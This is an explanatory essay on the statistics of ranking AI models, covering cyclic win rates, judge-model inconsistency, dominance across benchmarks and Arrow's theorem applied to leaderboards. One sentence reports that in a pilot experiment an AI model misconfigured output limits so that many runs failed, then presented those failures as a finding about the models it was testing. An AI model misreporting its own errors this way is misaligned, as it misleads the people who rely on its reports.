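Overall win rates can form a cycle even when the results on every single prompt are consistent. Condorcet found the same pattern in eighteenth-century elections, where majority preferences can form a cycle even if every voter has a consistent ranking. Suppose prompts are divided equally among coding, writing and mathematics, and the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly on each kind. On each kind, the best of three AI models beats the second 80 per cent of the time, the second beats the third 80 per cent of the time, and the best beats the third 94 per cent of the time.

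| Kind of prompt | Order, best first | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A, B, C | 80% | 80% | 6% |
| Writing | B, C, A | 6% | 80% | 80% |
| Mathematics | C, A, B | 80% | 6% | 80% |
| All prompts | none | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The cycle depends on the mix of prompts. If coding made up 60 per cent of the prompts and the other two kinds 20 per cent each, A would beat B and B would beat C about 65 per cent of the time, and A would beat C about 64 per cent of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity would hold again, with A ranked first. Okahara and colleagues describe mixtures of this kind as a common explanation for intransitive results. Majorities of metrics can form cycles just as majorities of voters can, a problem related to Arrow's theorem on combining rankings. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found such a cycle among models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice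 benchmark.

Pooling prompts can also make ratings fit badly without causing a cycle. Suppose that on half the prompts B and C are equally good, and A beats each of them 90 per cent of the time. On the other half, A and B are equally good, and each beats C 90 per cent of the time. Ratings fit each half perfectly. Over all prompts, A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time. Ratings based on those two results predict that A beats C 84.5 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 90. A failure of additivity on a leaderboard may therefore reflect varied prompts, and it doesn't by itself show that ratings would fail on a narrower set of tasks.

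### Separating the rating part from the cyclic part

The *Hodge decomposition*, a result from geometry, can be used to measure how far win rates are from fitting a set of ratings. The first step is to convert each win rate to log-odds, ln(p(AB)/p(BA)), which equals the difference in ratings under the Bradley–Terry model. The decomposition then splits the log-odds for all pairs into a rating part and a cyclic part, in exactly one way. The rating part consists of differences between ratings, so it sums to zero around any loop of models. The cyclic part is the remainder, which can have a nonzero sum around a loop. When every pair has a win rate, each model's rating is its average log-odds against all the models, counting zero against itself.

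For win rates of 70, 70 and 60 per cent, the split is:

| Pair | Log-odds | Rating part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| C over A | −0.41 | −0.84 | 0.43 |

The log-odds sum to 1.29 around the loop, and the decomposition assigns a third of that, 0.43, to each pair as the cyclic part. By sum of squares, the cyclic part accounts for about 35 per cent of the total. The three models still do not form a cycle, because the rating part outweighs the cyclic part between C and A. They would form one only if the cyclic part exceeded 0.84 for each pair. A large cyclic part is therefore evidence against ratings, but a ranking may still exist.

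Real votes always give some cyclic part by chance, so the next step is a statistical test. With 100 votes for each pair, the sum of 1.29 is about 3.5 standard errors from zero, which would rarely happen by chance. With 20 votes for each pair, it is about 1.6, so an evaluator couldn't rule out the Bradley–Terry model.

With more than three competitors, a test has to combine evidence from many loops. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops such tests, mainly for comparisons that record a margin, such as the points difference in a basketball game. The method fits ratings by least squares, then adds up the squared gaps between each pair's average margin and the difference in their ratings, weighted by the number of comparisons. It compares this total with what chance would give if ratings were correct. In simulations with 30 competitors, 10 comparisons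 per pair and two overlapping cyclic triples, this test detected the misfit 81.8 per cent of the time. The standard test, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published in 1940, counts cyclic triples and detected the misfit 7.8 per cent of the time.

Singh and Davidov prove that if the comparisons contain no loops, ratings can match every result exactly, so the test can't detect a failure of additivity. This applies to any leaderboard that compares every model only with a single baseline, however many prompts it uses. Singh and Davidov also give a version of the test for the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces margins with shares of wins. They report that it works in preliminary experiments but don't consider it fully satisfactory, because it doesn't account for the win-or-lose nature of the data.

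These tests assume that ratings fit and look for evidence that they do not. Positive evidence for a ranking requires the opposite approach, so *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) starts by assuming that the weak condition fails. For each triple, the test measures how far the observed win rates are from the nearest set that would violate the condition. The smallest of these distances is the test statistic, and if it exceeds 4.23, the evaluator can conclude at the 5 per cent level that a ranking exists. The threshold is the same for any number of competitors.

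In the example with win rates of 70, 70 and 60 per cent, the nearest violation lowers A's win rate against C to 50 per cent. With 100 votes per pair, the statistic is 4.03, slightly too small to establish that the models have a ranking, although the same votes would be enough to reject Bradley–Terry ratings. Toyoda tried the test only on simulated comparisons. The test also requires the same number of votes for every pair, which voting sites don't provide.

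### Cycles that come from the judge

Many evaluators have replaced human voters with a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. The same judge can then compare all three pairs of answers that models A, B and C gave to one prompt. If it prefers A's answer to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's, the cycle comes from the judge, because the answers stay the same.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran this test on 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that ranks models by their win rate against GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo judged pairs of stored answers from 20 models, giving the probability that one answer was better. Since judges often favour the first answer, the researchers showed each pair twice in each order and averaged the four results.

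Across four triples of models, chosen so that some were close in strength and others far apart, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of prompts and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 20.9 to 22.9 per cent. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest for the triple whose members were all similar in strength.

Most of these violations came from ties rather than cycles. The researchers treated any average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and counted a violation if A tied with B and B with C but A beat C. Ties defined by a margin often behave this way, as with Luce's cups of coffee, and needn't indicate confusion. Without the tie band, the rates fell to 0.25–2.9 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25–2.0 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples.

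The order of presentation explains much of the remaining violations. For the triple of similar models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences on all three pairs stayed the same when the order changed on 217 prompts, and only one of those prompts gave a violation, even with the tie band. The other 588 prompts gave 67. Asking the judge to reason step by step made its preferences less sensitive to order, but raised the number of violations from 68 to 153. A checklist of criteria reduced the number of violations only slightly.

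A low rate of cycles doesn't show that a judge is good. GPT-3.5-Turbo was sensitive to the order of the answers on more than 96 per cent of prompts, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it produced few strict cycles because of other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers. A judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle, but its ratings would measure length.

The cycles disappeared at the level of whole models, where GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, averaged over all prompts, gave no cycle in any of the 1,140 triples formed by the 20 models. One cycle appeared when the researchers kept only one of the four judging calls for each comparison, chosen at random: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

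The win rates still didn't fit Bradley–Terry ratings exactly. GPT-4-Turbo won 50 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus. The ratings therefore imply that GPT-4-Turbo should also win 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 per cent. The three rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and the discrepancy is small. It would be about 1.5 standard errors if the figures were shares of 805 independent votes, although the true uncertainty may be lower because the judge gives probabilities and sees the same prompts each time.

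Xu and colleagues also ranked the models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20 per cent of the models held the same position in every ranking, and on average two rankings agreed on the positions of 61 per cent of the models. If strong stochastic transitivity held and the win rates were exact, all 20 rankings would agree apart from ties. However, these figures overstate how much the order as a whole depends on the baseline, because they count only exact matches in position, and small errors can swap models of similar strength.

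They recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.821 to 0.863. Among 20 models, that is about four more of the 190 pairs in the same order. The improvement is modest, and it doesn't show that the ratings are additive, because the Bradley–Terry fit averages over any cyclic part of the results.

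Newer judges can be less consistent on harder material. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers and found cycles at rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. Each cycle involves answers to a single question, so these rates measure the judges' consistency and don't show that the models that wrote the answers form cycles.

Repeating a comparison can't replace a check for cycles, because in principle a judge can give the same circular answers every time. It is also possible for a judge to produce a ranking with no cycles that changes completely on the next run. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had language models decide which of two homeless households, or which of two emergency patients, should get priority. They measured how few cycles a model produced in one run, and separately how similar its rankings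 were from run to run. A Llama model did best on the first measure and a Qwen model on the second.

### What human votes can show

On a voting site, each person sees two answers to a prompt, so nobody compares three models on the same request. If the pooled votes form a cycle, we can't tell from them whether voters were inconsistent or the models were better at different things. Pooling votes from people who want different things from an answer can also produce a cycle, just as pooling votes on different prompts can.

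Cycles appear in the raw votes. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists triples from an early Chatbot Arena dataset that violate each condition. RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy, three small models from 2023, violate even the weak condition. But a single cycle among models of similar strength is weak evidence of intransitivity. If three models are equally good, the majority in each pair is a coin toss, and a cycle appears in about a quarter of such triples.

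*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a way to check whether cycles in head-to-head votes could be due to chance. It takes 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, drops the ties, and keeps only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, which leaves 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. It then fits Bradley–Terry ratings, uses them to simulate the votes 2,000 times, and measures the cyclic part of each simulation. If the cyclic part of the real votes were larger than that of almost all the simulations, it would be hard to attribute to chance, though the paper notes that it could still come from pooling different prompts and voters.

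Even a large dataset may reveal little about any one triple. In the same data, the 32 models form 496 pairs, but only 74 have enough votes, and those have about 200 each. With that many votes per pair and true win rates near 50 per cent, we can detect a failure of additivity in a single triple only if one win rate is off by about 12 percentage points. We can detect smaller failures only by combining many triples.

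Ameli and colleagues provide indirect evidence from a much larger set of votes by testing whether more complicated models predict the votes better. The Bradley–Terry model has 129 ratings, one for each AI model. A version with 645 parameters divides each gap in ratings by a distance between the two AI models. On the votes used for fitting, the larger version reduced the average error in the predicted number of wins from 29.7 to 17.4. On a held-out tenth of the data, its error was 27.1, against 27.4 for the simple model. With ties excluded, the larger version did slightly worse on held-out data, with an error of 30.4 against 30.0.

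Most of the more complicated model's apparent gain didn't carry over to new data, which supports using simple ratings for prediction. This is weaker evidence that win rates are additive, because the more complicated model always satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity and so can't represent a cycle. Another kind of model might still fit better.

Ties were harder to fit. About 20 per cent of the votes were ties. One standard extension of Bradley–Terry assumes that voters declare a tie when two answers differ in quality by less than some threshold, as in a semiorder. With a single threshold for all pairs, the error on held-out ties was 67.4. Letting the threshold vary between pairs reduced it to 32.1, but adding still more parameters raised it to 66.4. How readily voters call a tie therefore depends on which models they are comparing, not only on the gap in ratings.

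### Cycles that come from the players

In a game, the rules decide the winner, so a cycle can't come from an inconsistent judge. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock beats always playing scissors, which beats always playing paper, which beats always playing rock. In more complex games, too, a strategy can be good against one opponent and bad against another without any player being better overall.

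Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, fitted a model that allows for such effects to professional matches of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. In the version that predicted results best, more than 70 per cent of triples violated a condition much like strong stochastic transitivity. In these triples, some player does at least as well against the stronger of two opponents as against the weaker one. Such violations are far more common than cycles. If win rates were random, three quarters of triples would violate the strong condition, but only a quarter would be cycles. The result suggests that a single ranking predicts little about who beats whom in that game, but it doesn't mean that 70 per cent of triples are cycles.

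Basketball shows a milder version. Singh and Davidov applied their test to nine seasons of the National Basketball Association and rejected additive ratings at the 5 per cent level in every one, though only narrowly in 2023–24. For that season, a search of the win rates found cycles involving 12 of the 30 teams. The teams involved changed a good deal from year to year. A team in a cycle one season had a 51 per cent chance of being in one the next, compared with 39 per cent for other teams.

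Xu and colleagues cite research by Wojciech Czarnecki and others, who found that in real games cycles are most common among players of middling skill and become rarer towards the top and bottom. A game tournament between AI systems could therefore produce a clear winner and a clear loser while leaving the systems in the middle without a consistent order.

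## Models that cannot be ranked against each other

A head-to-head vote picks a winner unless the voter declares a tie, but results on separate tasks may favour different models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Astra led the overall index by 166 to 164, but someone who mainly needs software written has little reason to rank it above Fable.

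### Dominance across tasks

The inclusion order extends from single items to whole tasks, and still requires no decision about weights. Write A ≿ B if A scores at least as high as B on every task. If A also scores higher on at least one task, A *dominates* B. Consider three models:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Model C | 50 | 90 | 60 |

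A dominates B, but C has no place relative to either, because it does best on mathematics and worst on coding.

If A scores at least as high as B on every task, and B at least as high as C, then A scores at least as high as C on every task. If two models each score at least as high as the other on every task, all their scores are equal, and we can count them as one model. The relation "scores at least as high on every task" is therefore a *partial order*. Unlike in a weak order, some pairs may have no order.

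Dominance depends only on the order of the scores within each task. Squaring every mathematics score in the table therefore doesn't change which models dominate which. Neither does adding a duplicate of the coding task, though an average would then count coding twice.

### One number or several

Giving each model a single number cannot represent a partial order that has an incomparable pair, because any two numbers have an order. If some φ represented the order in the table, either φ(B) ≥ φ(C) or φ(C) ≥ φ(B) would hold. The first would require B to score at least as high as C on every task, but C scores higher on mathematics. The second would require C to score at least as high as B on every task, but B scores higher on coding.

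A number can still respect the order in one direction, with φ(A) > φ(B) whenever A dominates B. Any weighted average with positive weights does this, but it also invents an order for the incomparable pairs:

| Weights (coding, mathematics, translation) | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 66.7 | A, C, B |
| 2, 1, 1 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 | A, B, C |
| 1, 3, 1 | 66.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 | C, A, B |

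If model A ranks above model B and model C cannot be ranked against either, every complete ranking compatible with those comparisons puts A above B, but C can come first, second or last. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order can be extended to a complete ranking without reversing any pair. There are usually many such rankings, and the scores don't favour one of them.

The alternative is to give each model several numbers, φ₁ to φₖ, so that A ≿ B exactly when φᵢ(A) ≥ φᵢ(B) for every i. Economists call this a *multi-utility representation*. The task scores themselves form one, but fewer numbers may be enough. In the table above, the coding and mathematics scores alone reproduce the order. The smallest number of functions that suffices is the *order dimension* of the partial order, a concept that Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller introduced in 1941. Toshio Hiraguchi proved that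 for four or more models, the order dimension is at most half the number of models. Five models therefore need at most two numbers each, even if they are tested on a hundred tasks.

Six models may need three. Suppose there are three tasks. Models X₁, X₂ and X₃ are specialists, and each solves only the task with its own number. Models Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ each solve everything except the task with their own number. Y₂ dominates X₁, since it solves task 1 and another task besides, and likewise for every X and Y with different numbers. But X₁ and Y₁ are incomparable, so at least one function must place X₁ above Y₁. The same holds for X₂ and Y₂, and for X₃ and Y₃. One function can't do this for two of the pairs. If it placed X₁ above Y₁ and X₂ above Y₂, then, since Y₁ dominates X₂ and Y₂ dominates X₁, it would give

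φ(X₁) > φ(Y₁) > φ(X₂) > φ(Y₂) > φ(X₁),

which is impossible. Each pair needs its own function.

Each of these numbers is only ordinal, since applying any strictly increasing function to it preserves the order. Adding them together again requires a choice of weights. Chance errors can also raise the dimension, because a single reversed score is enough to make two models incomparable.

### How often one model leads on everything

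Suppose a separate coin flip decides which of two models scores higher on each of ten tasks. The chance that one model leads on all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. Among 100 models there are 4,950 pairs, so dominance would rank only about ten of those pairs.

Real tasks aren't independent, since a model that is good at one is often good at others. Suppose A's lead over B on each task is the sum of a part common to all tasks and a part specific to that task. If all these parts vary independently with the same symmetric distribution, the correlation between A's leads on any two tasks is 0.5. A leads on all n tasks when the sum of the common part and the lowest task-specific part is positive. This has probability 1/(n + 1), because it is equivalent to one particular variable being the smallest of n + 1 independent variables with the same distribution. B has the same chance, so one model leads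 on every task in 2/(n + 1) of pairs. For ten tasks, that is 18 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent if the tasks were independent.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis that uses OpenLLM Leaderboard results, reports an average rank correlation of 0.64 between pairs of the 19 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks. If every pair of subtasks had that correlation and the scores followed a normal distribution, one model would lead on all 19 in about a fifth of pairs of models, compared with 1 in 262,144 if a coin flip decided each subtask. When the thesis removes the part of each score that the model's number of parameters predicts, the average correlation falls to 0.48. Under the same assumptions, one model would then lead on all 19 subtasks in about a tenth of pairs.

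These shares are rough because the correlations vary widely. Two subtasks about tables and coloured objects correlate at 0.93, and two randomly chosen models would rank in the same order on both about 89 per cent of the time. A subtask on sports and one on detecting lies correlate at only 0.11, and the two models would rank in the same order on both about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. A few weakly correlated pairs of subtasks can make many models incomparable.

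### What the common dimension consists of

Factor analysis explains correlations among tests by a small number of unobserved traits, or factors. In the thesis, a single factor accounts for 72 per cent of the variance that the 19 subtasks share and has the largest weight of any factor on 15 of them. This is the strongest evidence that one dimension underlies benchmark results. But the logarithm of the parameter count predicts nearly half the factor's variation (R² = 0.47). The thesis concludes that such factors are largely a proxy for model size and don't identify a capability. The variation that size doesn't predict could reflect the training data or method.

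The figure of 72 per cent also depends on the scale of the scores. After the thesis applied a logistic transformation, the largest factor accounted for 41 per cent of the shared variance and the next for 36 or 37 per cent. The change of scale caused this difference, since the result was similar whether or not the analysis included parameter count. The transformation changes the distances between scores, which factor analysis depends on, but it leaves every dominance verdict the same.

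We also learn little about two leading models from a strong common factor among thousands of models. The OpenLLM Leaderboard includes models of very different sizes, so in many pairs one model is better at almost everything. If two models are equal on the common factor, only the task-specific parts of their scores separate them, and with ten tasks, the chance that one beats the other on all of them returns to 1 in 512. The models that buyers most want to compare are therefore the least likely to be rankable against each other.

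### Tied, incomparable or not yet distinguished

Two models are tied under dominance only if they match on every task. They are incomparable if each beats the other on at least one task. Sometimes the evaluator has too little data to tell how two models compare. More testing can settle that, but if the models are truly incomparable, it will only confirm it.

A single published score can hide whether two models are tied, cannot be compared, or haven't yet been distinguished by the tests. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166 on Epoch's index in October, but equal index values don't imply equal results on the benchmarks behind them. On a leaderboard of 55 tasks that involve building 3D scenes, EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 a rating of 1,204,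 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1,176 to 1,232, and Claude Opus 5.5 a rating of 1,202. Opus's rating is well inside Sonnet's interval, so the tests haven't distinguished the two models, but this doesn't mean they are tied.

Chance errors can easily make a dominant model look incomparable with a weaker one. Suppose A is better than B on all ten tasks, by one standard error of the measured gap on each. Chance then reverses the measured order on each task 16 per cent of the time, and if the errors are independent, A leads on all ten only 18 per cent of the time (0.841¹⁰). To show that two models are incomparable, an evaluator needs a reliable lead for A on one task and a reliable lead for B on another. With 1,000 items per task and a margin of error of 3.9 points on each gap, a 6-point lead for A on coding and a 6-point deficit on mathematics would be enough, but if the deficit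 were only 2 points, A might still dominate.

### Evidence of uneven profiles

Some recent comparisons suggest that some leading models really are incomparable. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering.

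Epoch has also compared models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders check each result by hand against the rubric they would apply to an employee. Hong reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index. Fable had set the index record of 174 shortly before (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable would have led the index if it had been clearly better on every benchmark in it, so GPT-6.2 Astra probably does better on some of them. If so, neither model dominates the other once the hand-graded work is included in the comparison.

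The size of the gap is less certain. Epoch used 11 tasks when it ran the test in October. If the tasks all count equally, completely failing one instead of completely succeeding lowers a model's average by 9 points. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders' predecessors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent in that round.

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean a model is 65 per cent of the way to automating the work, because the requirements it met may be the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models under test. Epoch would hand over a task only at a score of 100 per cent. That standard is like dominance because the result must satisfy every item on the rubric,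 and extra quality on one item can't make up for failure on another.

Uneven results can also come from the setting where a model is used. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, tested models in business applications at the software company EPAM Systems. The same configuration change raised accuracy at classifying users' intentions by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 in another and had no effect in a third. Neither configuration is better in general, even for the same kind of task. Grynets and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, since some comparisons rest on small samples or single runs.

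### Disagreement between languages

Votes may differ between groups of users, just as scores differ between tasks. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to all the votes together, then separately to the votes in each language, language family and kind of task. The top five models in the global ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average between language families. Grok-4, one of the five, ranked last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

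Ratings for single languages were also far more spread out than the global ratings and fitted the votes in those languages much better. Splitting the votes by task alone helped little, so this study is stronger evidence of differences between language groups than between kinds of work.

The paper's other main figure is weaker evidence. The paper reports that 72 per cent of decisive votes cancel, meaning that each can be paired with an opposite vote on the same two models (its abstract puts the share at nearly two-thirds). Votes cancel at that rate if they split 64 to 36 on a typical pair of models, because the 36 minority votes cancel 36 of the majority votes. Such a split can arise when groups of voters want different things, but also when the two models give answers of similar quality.

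Small groups may also exaggerate the differences between languages. The analysis includes groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models. If a model wins all its votes in a group, its best-fitting Bradley–Terry rating is infinite, so a small amount of data can produce a wide spread of ratings. Random groups of votes gave much narrower spreads, which counts against this explanation if the random groups were as small as the language groups. A better test would be to predict new votes in each language from that language's ranking.

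### Orders between dominance and a single score

The simplest way to use a partial order is to list the models that no other model dominates, called the *Pareto set*. Grynets and colleagues compute such sets over measured attributes, which can include cost as well as quality. Using a Pareto set requires only that the evaluator has chosen the right attributes and can tell which score on each is better. It removes models that no buyer should prefer, however the attributes are weighted. But it becomes less useful as attributes are added. In the example with 100 models and ten coin-flip tasks, at least 90 models would be in the Pareto set on average, since only about ten pairs can be ranked.

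Evaluators can rank more pairs by making stronger assumptions about the scores:

| Relation | A ranks at or above B if | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | A scores at least as high on every task | the scores on each task are ordinal |
| First-order stochastic dominance | A is at least as likely to reach every threshold on a random task | scores on different tasks are also comparable |
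| Generalised stochastic dominance | A has at least as high an average under every value function that fits the known order and gaps | some gaps between scores are also comparable |
| Average score | A has at least as high an average | all gaps are comparable, on one scale |

Perrier applied first-order stochastic dominance to repeated runs of one system, but it also works across tasks. Suppose A scores 90, 60 and 50 on three tasks, and B scores 55, 80 and 45. B leads on the second task, so neither dominates task by task. In descending order, A's scores are 90, 60 and 50 and B's are 80, 55 and 45, so A is higher at every position. On a randomly chosen task, A is therefore at least as likely as B to score above any given threshold, and A ranks above B. This ranking assumes that a score of 55 means the same on every task, which would be a poor assumption on BBH because blind guessing scores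 far higher on some subtasks than on others.

Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, extend this idea to several criteria at once. They compare classifiers, which are programs that sort data into categories, and allow some criteria to be merely ordinal while others have meaningful gaps. Take two equally likely data sets, with accuracy in per cent and a grade for how easily people can interpret the classifier:

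| | Data set 1 | Data set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80, high | 60, high |
| Classifier B | 68, low | 68, low |

First-order stochastic dominance gives no verdict. B is certain to reach 65 per cent accuracy and A has only an even chance, but A may reach 70 and B never does. Now suppose that gaps in accuracy are comparable, and let u be any function that gives each combination of accuracy and grade a value consistent with this. The gap from 68 to 80 is larger than the gap from 60 to 68, so

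u(80, high) − u(68, high) > u(68, high) − u(60, high).

Rearranged, this means that A's two values add up to more than twice u(68, high). B's total is twice u(68, low), which is smaller. A therefore has the higher average under every permitted u, without anyone having to decide how many points of accuracy a better grade is worth.

The relation is transitive because ordering models by their average under each function is transitive, but it may leave some pairs unranked. It has a multi-utility representation, and the number of functions depends on what the evaluator knows about the scale. If no gaps are comparable, the method reduces to first-order stochastic dominance. If the gaps satisfy all the axioms of a difference structure, only one function remains, apart from the choice of unit and zero, and comparing averages ranks every pair.

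To compare models A and B, Jansen and colleagues use linear programming to find the permitted function that is least favourable to A. If A's average under that function is still at least as high as B's, A ranks at or above B. An evaluator can also require every improvement to add at least δ to the value, an idea they trace to Luce's work on just noticeable differences. Raising δ excludes more functions, so it can add rankings but not remove them. Even a small δ can make the accompanying statistical test much more sensitive while barely changing the order.

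The method's result for two classifiers doesn't depend on which others are compared, whereas adding a third can reverse their order under average rank. But the method needs scores that are comparable across data sets, which Jansen and colleagues think evaluators can achieve by specifying the problem in enough detail. The statistical test also treats the data sets as a sample from a larger population. Developers rarely choose benchmarks for language models that way, so a significant result may not carry over to other tasks.

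Moondra and colleagues propose publishing a set of several rankings, which they call a *portfolio*. A ranking covers a vote if it predicts the winner to within a chosen margin of error. Their algorithm starts with no rankings and repeatedly adds the one that covers the most uncovered votes, until the portfolio covers the required share of votes. On the Arena data, five rankings covered more than 96 per cent of votes, while the global ranking covered 21 per cent. A portfolio of six models covered twice as many votes as the global top six.

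High coverage is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a vote counts as covered if any ranking in the portfolio predicts it. A ranking and its reverse would together cover every decisive vote between models with sufficiently different ratings, but would not help a user choose a model. A stricter measure would check each vote only against the ranking for the voter's language, which is available to the site before the vote.

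## Combining many tasks into one ranking

A partial order usually allows many complete rankings, and a leaderboard publishes only one. An evaluator can choose that ranking by election, treating the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. Each task's vote is the order of the models by score. The voters can also be metrics, so that accuracy, speed and brevity each rank the same models on one task. Social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into a collective decision, has covered rules for such elections since the eighteenth century.

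Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, distinguish two kinds of benchmark. Cardinal benchmarks combine scores, usually by averaging them. Ordinal benchmarks use only the ranking on each task. HELM began as an ordinal benchmark that ranked models by *mean win rate*, the share of other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over all tasks. Unlike cardinal benchmarks, ordinal benchmarks don't assume that scores on different tasks are comparable. However, Arrow's impossibility theorem, from economics, limits how well they can combine rankings.

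### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

Kenneth Arrow published the theorem in 1950, when he was a young economist working on how a society could rank its options. The modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) has five conditions, which translate to benchmarks as follows:

| Condition | What it requires of a benchmark |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible combination of task rankings |
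| Social ordering | The result is a weak order, so it never contains a cycle |
| Weak Pareto | If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too |
| Non-dictatorship | No single task settles the order of every pair whatever the other tasks show |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of A and B depends only on how each task orders A and B |

With at least three models and at least two tasks, no rule meets all five conditions. A leaderboard that copied the coding ranking would meet all of them except non-dictatorship.

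Arrow let a voting rule use only people's rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Averaging a coding score with a translation score faces the same objection, unless somebody can say how many points of translation are worth one point of coding.

Arrow's independence condition compares two possible sets of votes on a fixed set of candidates. Zhang and Hardt restate it for lists of models, so that it also covers adding a model to a leaderboard. If each task still ranks models A and B in the same order, adding another model must not change their overall order.

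### Why independence does the damage

The proof uses *decisive* groups of tasks. A group is decisive if, for any two models, the overall ranking puts one above the other whenever every task in the group does. By weak Pareto, all the tasks together form a decisive group. The proof then shows that every decisive group of two or more tasks contains a smaller decisive group.

Split a decisive group into two parts, G and H, and suppose the tasks rank three models like this:

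| Tasks | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G | A, B, C |
| H | B, C, A |
| All others | C, A, B |

This pattern produces majority cycles. G and H both rank B above C, so B is above C overall. If A is also above C overall, then the overall ranking of A and C matches G's and contradicts every other task's, because only G ranks A above C. If A is not above C, then B must be above A, because B is above C. The overall ranking of A and B then matches H's and contradicts every other task's, because only H ranks B above A.

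The argument so far covers only one set of task rankings. Suppose the overall ranking followed G in that case and put A above C. By independence, the order of A and C can't depend on the position of B, so the overall ranking must put A above C whenever G ranks A above C and the other tasks rank C above A.

The result extends to other pairs. Suppose G ranks the models A, C, B, and every other task ranks C above both A and B but may order A and B either way. The combined ranking puts A above C by the previous step and C above B by weak Pareto, so it puts A above B. By independence, this doesn't depend on where the tasks rank C, so G is decisive for A over B. Repeating the argument shows that G is decisive for every pair. The evaluator can then keep splitting G in the same way until one task is decisive by itself, which makes it a dictator.

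Without independence, the proof cannot extend beyond the first combination of rankings. A rule could put A above C in that combination because G ranks B between them, treating this as a sign of a wide gap, and then put C above A when G ranks B elsewhere.

Saari argues in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems* that independence throws away the information that each voter's ranking is transitive. If three tasks rank the models ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The counts would be the same if two tasks each put A above B, B above C and C above A, and the third reversed all three comparisons. A rule that treats each pair separately can't distinguish the consistent rankings from the circular results, so we shouldn't expect it always to produce a consistent ranking.

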